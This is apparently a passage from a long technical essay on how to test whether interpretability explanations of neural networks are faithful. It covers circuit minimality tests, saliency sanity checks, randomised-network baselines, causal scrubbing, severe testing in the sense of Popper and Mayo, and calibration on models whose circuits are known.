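To find unnecessary edges, Shi and colleagues first estimated how much a circuit's score changes when they remove an edge that does nothing useful. They added a random path to the circuit, assumed that the new edges were irrelevant, removed one of them and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. An edge in the circuit counts as unnecessary if the effect of removing it cannot be distinguished from these recorded changes. The circuit passes if they find no such edge.

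Because the test covers many edges at once, the significance level was divided by the number of edges, so that a good circuit is less likely to fail by chance. This correction also makes each unnecessary edge harder to detect, which makes a pass more likely. With thousands of reference edges, the test still had enough power to find flaws. The greater-than circuit was equally faithful after about half its edges were removed, and the indirect object circuit after about a fifth were removed.

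It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passed the minimality test, because the paper contradicts itself. The main table lists the circuit as passing, and the text explains that the reference edges had almost no effect, so even tiny effects stood out. But the appendix reports that only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differed significantly from the reference. Even a minimal circuit may not be faithful, since it can have no spare edges and still lack some that it needs.

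Shi and colleagues describe a pass on any of the idealised tests as strong evidence that a circuit has the corresponding property. Most of the circuits from trained models failed, which supports their view that the tests are demanding. But a test that detects flaws in one circuit may miss them in another if there is less data or the error is of a different kind. Nobody has measured the severity of the independence test for the induction circuit.

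### Comparing a network with a scrambled copy

Random circuits are one way to represent chance. Researchers can also randomise the network, as in the test of scrambled networks from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. This kind of randomisation became popular through work on saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight the pixels that mattered to the output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image. The detector doesn't use the model, but its outlines still look like a reasonable explanation because objects have edges and a good classifier probably relies on objects.

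They therefore compared each method's maps before and after replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. In one version they randomised the layers in sequence, starting from the output, and in another they randomised a single layer at a time. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

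Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights or labels did. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Other methods gave mixed results. The maps from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still showed a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they compared the maps numerically, including whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the similarity to the original maps vanished almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

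Failing this check is a strong result, because a map that stays the same when the model's knowledge is destroyed cannot explain that knowledge. Adebayo and colleagues presented the check as a way to reject unsuitable methods before using them.

A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. For example, a method could use the weights to seed a random number generator and then colour the pixels at random. Any change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the method would pass with the best possible score even though its maps explain nothing.

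Some later papers have nevertheless treated a pass as evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its image classifier's maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Such a change rules out a method that ignores the weights, but the random colouring would change just as much.

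The results of the check also depend on how researchers run it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects and trained separate models to respond to different objects, such as one to name a digit and another to name a shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the object that determined each model's answer and looked different from the maps of a random network. The paper concludes that the check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights. These findings weaken the original verdict against guided backpropagation, at least as a claim about all tasks.

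### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a huge number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

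The researchers reproduced the effect in BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They gave the random network 300 film reviews and found activations that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, and it did better than chance. Researchers often take an accurate probe as a sign that a network has learned to represent the label, but this network had learned nothing.

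Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations, but it does not fix the problem with probes. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn to use those words itself. The probe's accuracy on scrambled networks is therefore a better baseline than random guessing.

The choice of baseline made a large difference in three experiments:

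- **Sentiment.** Probes on all layers of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 100 scrambled versions of the network.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes on BERT's activations identified nouns, verbs and other parts of speech well. Against scrambled networks, only the middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller.
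- **Places.** Probes on Pythia-160m, another language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The model's input layer, which represents each word separately, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers on top, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improved on this, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant.

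These results are the best argument for testing against scrambled networks. A paper that compared its probes only with guessing would have reported that every layer of BERT had learned about sentiment, with large effects and small p-values. Comparing them with scrambled networks removes the support for that claim. In the experiment on places, it leaves a smaller but better supported claim that the trained layers add something to what the words already contain. The test also takes little compute, because twenty scrambled networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 and many methods don't require training a new model.

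Despite the sentiment result, BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over scrambled networks grew in the later layers. The paper similarly argues that a layer that fails the test may still contain part-of-speech information, but that much of this information was already available in the words.

The paper calls the removal of dead-salmon results "a low bar". A trained network differs from a scrambled one in almost every way, so an explanation can do better on the trained network while capturing very little of what that network learned. Researchers can make the test stricter by randomising less. For example, they can scramble a single block of layers, or use a version of the model from partway through training, to see whether the explanation depends on something more specific. But no comparison of this kind measures how closely the explanation matches the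 model or rules out a different explanation that fits the network equally well.

### Comparing an attribution with random features

Tests against chance can also show whether an individual feature matters. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) describe a photograph of two impala that an image classifier labels correctly with a probability of 0.904. LIME picked out only the impala on the left as important. When the researchers replaced it with plausible background, the probability fell only to 0.898, so the animal had hardly mattered. When they replaced the impala on the right, which their own test selected, the probability fell to 0.307.

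Burns and colleagues were concerned with false discoveries, features that a method reports as important when they are not. An oncologist might use a model to choose a treatment and receive a list of genes that supposedly explain the choice. If the list includes genes the model ignored, the oncologist may draw the wrong conclusion about the model or the cancer. Their main test controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the features reported.

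They also point out that a neural network usually combines all its inputs, so changing any feature changes the output by at least a tiny amount. The null hypothesis that a feature has exactly no effect is then always false, and we learn nothing about the feature by rejecting it. They therefore tested whether the model's output was surprisingly high compared with its output after they replaced the feature with uninformative values.

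In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whole attributions against chance. They kept the 20% of words with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original confidence remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats.

The comparison covered seven language models, four English datasets and two attribution methods, which makes 56 combinations. In 18 of them, the attribution did worse than random words on average. Most of the 18 involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Some of these results may be noise, since two of the 18 win rates were above 49% and only two were below 40%.

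A raw faithfulness score can hide such failures. In another experiment, Basu and Chakraborty scored the individual steps of models' written reasoning by comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the chosen steps are deleted. One combination, with a large Llama model, had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, which looks excellent. But its win rate was 19%, so deleting random steps usually lowered confidence even more. The raw score and the win rate led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 comparisons. In 49 of those 53, only the raw score was favourable, so a researcher who reported it alone would have presented attributions as faithful when random choices did as well or better.

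But Basu and Chakraborty go further and label an attribution "faithful" when its win rate is above 60%. An attribution at that threshold loses to about two in five random selections. Averaged over the 500 inputs they used for each dataset, a 60% win rate may be reliably better than chance, but the attribution could still describe the model poorly.

In their worked example, they call a result strong faithfulness even though it would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. For the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", an attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" and beats 46 of the 50 random sets, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/51, or about 0.098, by their formula. When they replace the other words with words from different reviews instead of deleting them, the same attribution beats only 68% of the random sets, and the p-value rises to 0.33.

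The type of ablation also changed results on real data. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for attention was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. The same attribution was therefore well above chance with one type of ablation and below chance with the other. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two types of ablation and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

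A very small p-value can show that attributions do better than chance without showing how accurate they are. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests whether attributions reflect a forecasting model's actual behaviour. The researchers took 30 sales histories at random from a panel of 174,685 and masked parts of each one, in order of their attribution scores or in random order. Masking by score degraded the forecasts much faster, with p-values of about 0.0001 or less. The paper concludes that the attribution order is "decisively more faithful than random", which is a fair description of the average result. The p-values show that this average advantage is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample, but they don't show how many of the 30 attributions were accurate, or how accurate they were.

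Failing to beat chance can also mislead. Basu and Chakraborty tested four attribution methods on five datasets with BERT, this time with 100 random sets per prediction. In 17 of the 20 combinations of method and dataset, no prediction had a significant result. The attributions may have been no better than random words, but the design of the test could also explain this.

With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. To control the false discovery rate at 0.10, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks all the p-values and compares the one in position $k$ with $0.10 \times k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests. If it covers 500 predictions, even the smallest possible p-value qualifies only when

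$$\frac{1}{101} \le \frac{0.10 \times k}{500}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k \ge 50$$

The procedure can then find either at least 50 significant attributions out of 500 or none. If 40 attributions beat every random set and the rest were ordinary, the reported share would be zero. The three combinations with nonzero shares had 11%, 33% and 57%, all above the 10% minimum. Some of the 17 zeros may therefore be due to too few random sets rather than to attributions that are no better than chance.

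## What surviving an attempted refutation shows

A researcher who concludes that an explanation is faithful because it passed a test usually reasons as follows:

1. If the explanation is faithful, it will pass the test.
2. The explanation passed the test.
3. Therefore, the explanation is faithful.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because an unfaithful explanation can also pass a test. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The same reasoning would prove that any coin that lands heads has heads on both sides, since a two-headed coin always lands heads, but an ordinary coin also lands heads half the time.

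A single failure can refute an explanation, provided the first premise is true. If a faithful explanation would have passed the test and this one did not, then it is not faithful.

To infer faithfulness from a pass, the researcher needs a different first premise, that an unfaithful explanation would fail the test. Researchers can seldom establish this, but they may be able to show that an unfaithful explanation would *probably* fail. For example, an ordinary coin lands heads ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten heads in a row are good evidence that a coin is not ordinary. But they are poor evidence that it has two heads rather than a weight that makes it land heads 99% of the time, because the weighted coin would produce ten heads in a row on about 90% of attempts.

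### Popper and Mayo

In *Popper's Deductivism*, an excerpt from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) held that no number of passed tests can establish a general theory. However many white swans we see, the next one may be black. Scientists can still deduce predictions from a theory and check them. A false prediction refutes the theory, but if the prediction is true, a later test may still overthrow the theory. Popper called a theory that has stood up to severe tests "corroborated", and denied that corroboration makes it true or even probable.

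The consultant's 40% rule is a general claim of this kind. But a lender still has to decide whether to rely on it, and Popper's view is little help in judging how strongly a particular pass supports the rule.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that surviving a test is evidence for a claim when the test was severe. This requires that the data agree with the claim and that, if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. *The Error Statistical Philosophy* (2021) keeps part of Popper's caution, holding that failure to falsify a hypothesis rarely justifies accepting it as true but does justify ruling out errors that the test would probably have uncovered.

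This gives a way to interpret a retained null hypothesis. In a variant of an example from Mayo, researchers test whether the average temperature of a body of water exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements, whose average has a standard error of 1 degree, and plan to reject the null hypothesis if that average is 152 or more. The average is 151, so they retain the null hypothesis. If the true temperature were 153, they would have measured an average above 151 about 98% of the time, so they have good evidence that it is below 153. If the true temperature were 150.5, they would have measured an average above 151 only 31% of the time, so they have poor evidence that it is below 150.5. The severity of the test depends on which conclusion they draw.

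### The chance of missing the postcode rule

The 40% rule and the lender's model disagree on 1 applicant in 500, so a randomly chosen applicant has a 0.998 chance of showing no disagreement. The chance that a random sample of $n$ applicants misses the fault altogether is

$$P(\text{no disagreement found}) = 0.998^n$$

With 100 applicants, this is about 0.82. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching the fault needs

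$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998} \approx 1{,}497$$

or about 1,500 applicants.

If a fault of this size were present, an auditor would still write "no disagreement found" 82% of the time after testing 100 applicants, but only 5% of the time after testing 1,500. The statement is therefore very weak evidence against such a fault after the smaller audit, but good evidence after the larger one.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of catching it with 100 applicants | With 500 | With 1,500 |
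|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

A small change to the pass mark can greatly reduce the chance of catching a fault. Suppose the auditor dismisses a single mismatch as a probable data-entry error and fails the rule only after finding two. With 100 applicants, the chance of catching the fault then falls from 18% to less than 2%.

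Choosing applicants more carefully can help more than enlarging the sample. If the lender serves 400 postcodes, the auditor could check one low-debt applicant from each. That would be certain to catch the fault if the model refuses every low-debt applicant from the affected postcode. A random sample of 400 applicants would catch it only 55% of the time.

### Limits of a severe pass

One objection to Mayo's account is that Newton's theory of gravitation passed many tests that could not have distinguished it from general relativity, which later replaced it. If a severe test is one that a false theory would probably fail, none of those tests was severe. Mayo answers that scientists test for particular errors, and that at any stage the evidence supports only limited parts of a theory.

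The same restriction applies to the loan audit. Checking 1,500 applicants is a severe test for a fault that affects 1 in 500 of the lender's ordinary applicants, but it tests the model's decisions, not how the model reaches them.

Severity also depends on how many explanations the researcher tried. Suppose the consultant proposes 20 false rules, each wrong about 1 applicant in 500, and the auditor checks each one on a fresh sample of 1,500 applicants. Each rule has a 5% chance of surviving, so the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the consultant reports only a rule that survived, its survival is weak evidence that the rule is faithful to the model.

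Mayo uses this kind of selection to criticise Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data are about 20 times as probable if the surviving rule is right as if it has a 1-in-500 fault, and that ratio is the same whether the consultant tried one rule or 20. A Bayesian could reply that rules from a long list of guesses were less probable to begin with, but the reader of the audit can allow for that only if the consultant discloses the list.

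Even without selective reporting, passing a severe test does not show how probable an explanation is. If only 1 of 100 candidate explanations is faithful and a test passes 5% of the rest, about six will pass, and about five of those will be unfaithful. Mayo accepts this, since severity measures how thoroughly a claim has been tested, not how probable it is.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, used Mayo's idea to design a test for one fault. A college may want an algorithm that predicts which applicants will succeed, but the algorithm may be better at predicting their race or gender. Coston's null hypothesis is that the algorithm predicts the forbidden characteristic at least as well as it predicts one of the permitted outcomes, such as grades. The algorithm passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis, so a faulty algorithm is unlikely to pass.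 In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats the result for race as inconclusive, because a sound algorithm may also not pass.

### Causal scrubbing

Severity is harder to calculate for an explanation of a model's inner workings, because researchers rarely know which faults to expect or how often they would show. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to derive a demanding test from the explanation itself, using a method called causal scrubbing that appeared in 2022. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes how it works.

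The researcher chooses a behaviour to explain, usually the model's low loss on a dataset, where loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping that pairs each step of the interpretation with a part of the model. Under the hypothesis, any part left out of the mapping is unimportant.

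For example, a model might take three numbers and report whether either of the first two is above 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C does nothing relevant. The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap:

- The researcher can replace the activation of an important part with its activation on another input that means the same thing. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take its value from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
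- The researcher can replace anything unimportant with its value on any input. This includes C's activation, and also the second and third numbers where they feed into A.

The algorithm works backwards from the model's output. For each important part that feeds into the output, it picks a random input on which the interpretation gives the required value. For each unimportant part, it picks any input at random. It repeats this for the parts that feed into those, until it reaches the model's input. The resulting run combines pieces from many inputs that agree only in the ways that matter under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss over many such runs should be about the same as the original model's.

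The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. If the original loss is 0.2, the random loss is 1.2 and the scrubbed loss is 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 80%.

The method can expose errors that researchers missed. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested their own explanation of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. The broad claims held up well, but some detailed claims about how the model represents information did not. The scores also sometimes did not match the researchers' sense of how well they understood the model.

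### False hypotheses that recover the loss

In 2023, other researchers tried causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct order gave an average squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. The error grew as the hypothesised order became more wrong, so in this case the score was a good guide to the quality of the hypothesis.

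Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had already warned that false hypotheses can also score well. They had hoped to check explanations as reliably as software checks mathematical proofs, but concluded that this would not work. They suspect no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

One problem is that the influences a hypothesis omits can cancel out. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score for the right answer, a second subtracts 3, and the rest of the network adds 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that credits all of it to the first component predicts it correctly while leaving out two real influences.

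The researchers who tested small programs found a similar problem in a program that adds a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under a false hypothesis, the program ignores this last number, so causal scrubbing may replace it at random:

| True last number | Replacement | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
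| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the swaps changed the answer on half the inputs. Checking each input individually or squaring the errors before averaging them would have exposed the fault. The squared errors average 4 for the original program and 6 for the scrubbed one.

A false hypothesis can even give the scrubbed model information that the original lacks. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe a game in which a model must name a binary digit that it cannot work out. In easy rounds, it guesses, gaining 2 points for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, a right answer gains 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, so the model says that it doesn't know and scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard rounds, it averages 0.25 points. The false hypothesis is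 that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing then replaces half the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model happened to guess that answer, and the average rises to about 2.6. A gain like this can hide a loss caused by something else the hypothesis left out.

In response to the 2023 findings, one of the method's developers said that causal scrubbing is best understood as a way to compute a strong prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction is wrong, the hypothesis has a problem, but a correct prediction does not verify it. The developer also suggested letting an opponent choose whichever swaps permitted by the hypothesis make it look worst. In the adding program, an opponent could replace the last number with +1 every time, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and show that the last number matters.

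Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues propose a related check, in which an opponent adds details to the hypothesis and looks for a large change in its prediction. In the example with three influences, adding the component that subtracts 3 changes the predicted total from 10 to 7, which shows that the hypothesis was incomplete. They have not solved the case where the opponent's description of the model's computation cannot be combined with the original one.

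Comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's on each input would also catch many cancellations. But Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prefer to compare average loss, because comparing individual outputs requires the hypothesis to account for noise. An explanation could correctly describe why a model performs well and still fail the output comparison because it does not reproduce the model's random errors.

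### True explanations that fail

A failed test refutes an explanation only if a faithful explanation would have passed. *Karl Popper and Falsificationism* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of a chemistry student who expects a liquid to turn blue but sees it turn green. The student would be wrong to announce that chemical theory is false, because a mistake in the experiment is far more likely. Similarly, a faithful explanation will pass if the test works properly, so a failure means that the explanation is unfaithful, the test is faulty, or both, but it does not show which.

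An ablation test may reject a correct explanation, because ablation can put a model into states that it never reaches on real inputs. Suppose one part of a network has the value +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network multiplies its answer by the size of this value, ignoring the sign. Since the size is always 1, a researcher can correctly say that the part carries no information that affects the answer. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing. But mean ablation replaces the value with its mean, which is 0, so every answer is multiplied by 0 and the correct explanation fails the test.

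A false explanation can also pass a test that uses mean ablation. Suppose a model uses a spare part whenever the signal from the main part disappears. If a researcher replaces the main part's value with its mean, the spare takes over and performance holds, so the main part appears to do nothing. If the researcher instead used the main part's value from another input, the signal would be present but wrong, and performance would drop. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prefer values from other inputs partly because these values keep each part within its normal range.

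Values that are each normal can form an abnormal combination, such as a cleaner's income with a property developer's debts. A reader of the work on causal scrubbing asked whether researchers could also make swaps that should change the model's behaviour and check that it changes. One of the method's developers replied that such swaps could take the model so far from its usual inputs that a correct explanation of its usual behaviour would fail.

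Researchers may also change too little or too much. An intervention is complete if it fully removes or alters the property being tested, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, compared several leading kinds of intervention and found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. An incomplete intervention can make an important property look irrelevant, and an unselective one can make an irrelevant property look important, so either can produce a false refutation.

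### How circuit scores vary with the test

This difficulty arises in practice with circuits. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. For the indirect object circuit, replacing values with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ablating at every position in the sentence gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit leaves out. The score rose when they calculated the means from more prompts, and it was higher when the right name came second in the sentence than when it came first.

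Scores also varied widely between individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A ratio can become this large when the full model's preference for the right name is close to zero. If that preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, for example, the circuit scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues still consider the wide spread a concern, since a circuit that matches the model only on average may do so because its errors offset one another. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

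A low score can mean that the circuit omits something important, or that the ablation removed something the circuit was not meant to include. For example, a correct explanation of why the model outputs one name rather than another could fail under zero ablation if the ablation also destroys the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all.

Researchers who blame the test when an explanation fails need to check that claim, because otherwise no result would ever count against an explanation. If abnormal values caused a failure under zero ablation, the explanation should pass when the replacement values come from suitable real inputs. If it still fails, abnormal values are a much less plausible cause. Researchers can also run the same test on a model whose correct explanation they already know. If that explanation fails, the test is at fault.

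### The call for falsifiable claims

No test can refute a claim that is too vague to be wrong. In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too little on claims that an experiment could contradict. They showed how to strengthen a claim about neurons that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves:

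| Strength | Claim | Main weakness or improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | These neurons are the foundation of how the network functions | It makes no definite prediction |
| Weak | If these neurons matter, the network should contain some | The network could contain them even if they didn't matter |
| Average | If the network needs these neurons for its best accuracy, ablating them will lower it | It predicts the result of an intervention |
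| Strong | Ablating neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are | It predicts where and how much accuracy will fall |

The strong version also includes the rival hypothesis that the network stores the feature across a combination of neurons. If that is true, ablating the combination should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

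A weak claim can easily survive a test even when the idea behind it is false. Morcos and Leavitt describe experiments that discouraged image classifiers from forming neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. The networks largely did not need such neurons, and some performed better with fewer of them. A researcher who only checked whether such neurons existed would have found them in ordinary networks and might have concluded they were important.

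A precise claim still needs a severe test: the 40% rule is precise, yet it survives most random samples of 100.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should not only be falsifiable, but also be reproducible under different conditions and useful for predicting new behaviour. They rated four families of methods against these three standards, by judgement rather than measurement, and none met all three. Attention maps met none. Probes met the reproducibility standard, and concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that experts have labelled, met the falsifiability standard. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many candidate concepts, were rated no better than "maybe" on any standard.

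Lee and colleagues' complaint differs from the one in 2020. Many researchers now make specific predictions about what will happen if they change a feature inside a model, but the results are often inconsistent. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, or may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Lee and colleagues cite a feature that researchers had linked to refusing requests, based on text formatted as chats. That interpretation did not hold for ordinary web text. This is evidence against the claim that the feature represents refusal everywhere, but the narrower claim about chats could still be true.

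## How often tests pass explanations known to be wrong

An audit of 100 applicants misses the postcode fault 82% of the time. Researchers can rarely calculate such a figure for a false explanation of a network's inner workings, but they can measure it using models whose workings they already know. They write a true explanation and a deliberately false one for each model, then run the test on both. Calibration means measuring both the share of false explanations that pass, called the false pass rate, and the share of true explanations that fail, called the false failure rate.

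The loan auditor could build 50 models that follow the 40% rule exactly and 50 that also refuse low-debt applicants from one postcode. With 100 applicants per audit, the test would pass the 40% rule for all of the first 50 models and about 41 of the second 50. The scrambled networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can also provide explanations known to be wrong, since any account of what those networks learned is false.

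### What a pass is worth

Suppose a test passes 190 of the 200 faithful explanations in a hypothetical set of 1,000. The share of passing explanations that are faithful then depends on how many of the 800 unfaithful ones also pass.

| | Test passes 40% of unfaithful explanations | Test passes 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations that pass | 190 | 190 |
| Unfaithful explanations that pass | 320 | 40 |
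| Chance that a passing explanation is faithful | 37% | 83% |
| Chance that a failing explanation is faithful | 2% | 1% |

These two tests both pass 95% of true explanations, so a researcher who tried them only on true explanations could not tell them apart. Failing means nearly the same thing on either test, but an explanation that passes the first is more likely to be false than true.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the candidates is faithful, and the test passes a share $t$ of faithful explanations and $f$ of unfaithful ones, then

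$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Calibration provides $t$ and $f$ but not $\pi$. If both rates hold for new explanations, a researcher can estimate $\pi$ from the share $q$ of new explanations that pass, since $\pi = (q - f)/(t - f)$. With the first test, a 51% pass rate implies that (0.51 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 20%, of the new explanations are faithful.

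A small calibration set provides little information about $f$. A test that passes a quarter of all false explanations would still reject all ten in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. To rule out a false pass rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a researcher has to test at least 59 false explanations and see none pass. The false explanations also have to resemble mistakes that researchers make. Almost any test can reject a rule that refuses applicants at random, so rejecting one doesn't show how often the test would pass a 45% rule.

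### Networks built around a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its creators proposed using the compiled models to calibrate interpretability methods, and the compiled models that Shi and colleagues tested were made with this tool. However, compiled networks are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*.

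Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary-looking networks to contain a chosen circuit. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. An earlier training method assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. It then ran the network on one input, replaced a part's value with the value that part had on another input, and trained the network to give the output that the program gives after the same swap.

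Networks trained this way matched the program on every such swap in the validation data, yet they contained more than the intended circuit. For example, suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ and the intended circuit is part A alone. A computes $3x + 2$, but parts B and C add $x$ and subtract $x$. On the input 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing A's value with its value on the input 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as expected if A is the whole circuit. Replacing B's value in the same way gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so B also affects the output.

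A test that swaps only the parts named in the explanation would pass a false claim that nothing else affects the output. Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit did affect the output in real networks, and they changed the training to penalise any such effect. Even then, whether the circuit is correct depends on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only parts inside the circuit affected the new networks' outputs, but with zero ablation some outside parts did too. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

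Two automatic methods for finding circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing, performed about equally well in earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had worked out by hand. On the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). These comparisons evaluate methods for finding circuits. To calibrate a *test* of circuits on the same networks, a researcher would remove or add edges in the known circuit and count how often the altered version still passes.

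### Measures of faithfulness on edited models

For explanations in words, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited facts in each model to make two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version should say no because it was edited to treat her as a researcher, and the other because it was edited to treat her as a lawyer. "She is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first version's answer and an unfaithful explanation of the second's.

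They used such pairs to calculate each measure's diagnosticity, a quantity that Chan and colleagues had introduced for attributions. It is the probability that a measure scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50%. Their study covered seven measures, four tasks and two language models, Qwen and Gemma. Four of the measures gave these results, with Qwen's figure first:

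| Measure | What it checks | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots lowers support for the answer | 82%, 28% | 55%, 55% | 43%, 27% | 52%, 47% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning leaves the answer alone | 56%, 56% | 56%, 51% | 61%, 58% | 51%, 54% |
| CC-SHAP, for reasoning | The same input words drive the reasoning and the answer | 56%, 60% | 32%, 94% | 54%, 51% | 49%, 54% |
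| Counterfactual edits | The explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Paraphrasing was the only one of the seven measures to score above 50% on every task with both models, but its advantage over guessing was small and statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. No measure was significantly above 50% on the multi-step questions. The filler-token measure usually picked the right explanation of Qwen's fact checking and the wrong explanation of Gemma's, so a researcher who calibrated it on Qwen would have been misled about Gemma.

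The zeros for Counterfactual edits come from ties, which Zaman and Srivastava count as misses. The test gives only a yes or no, and neither explanation in a pair is likely to mention a randomly inserted word, so both get the same result. The measure can't tell these pairs apart, but it doesn't rate the false explanation higher, which would be worse.

Some of the labels for which explanation is faithful are also doubtful. The edits were checked by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the other one. It nearly always was for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies. The CC-SHAP results of 32% and 94% on analogies may therefore reflect failed edits as much as the measure itself.

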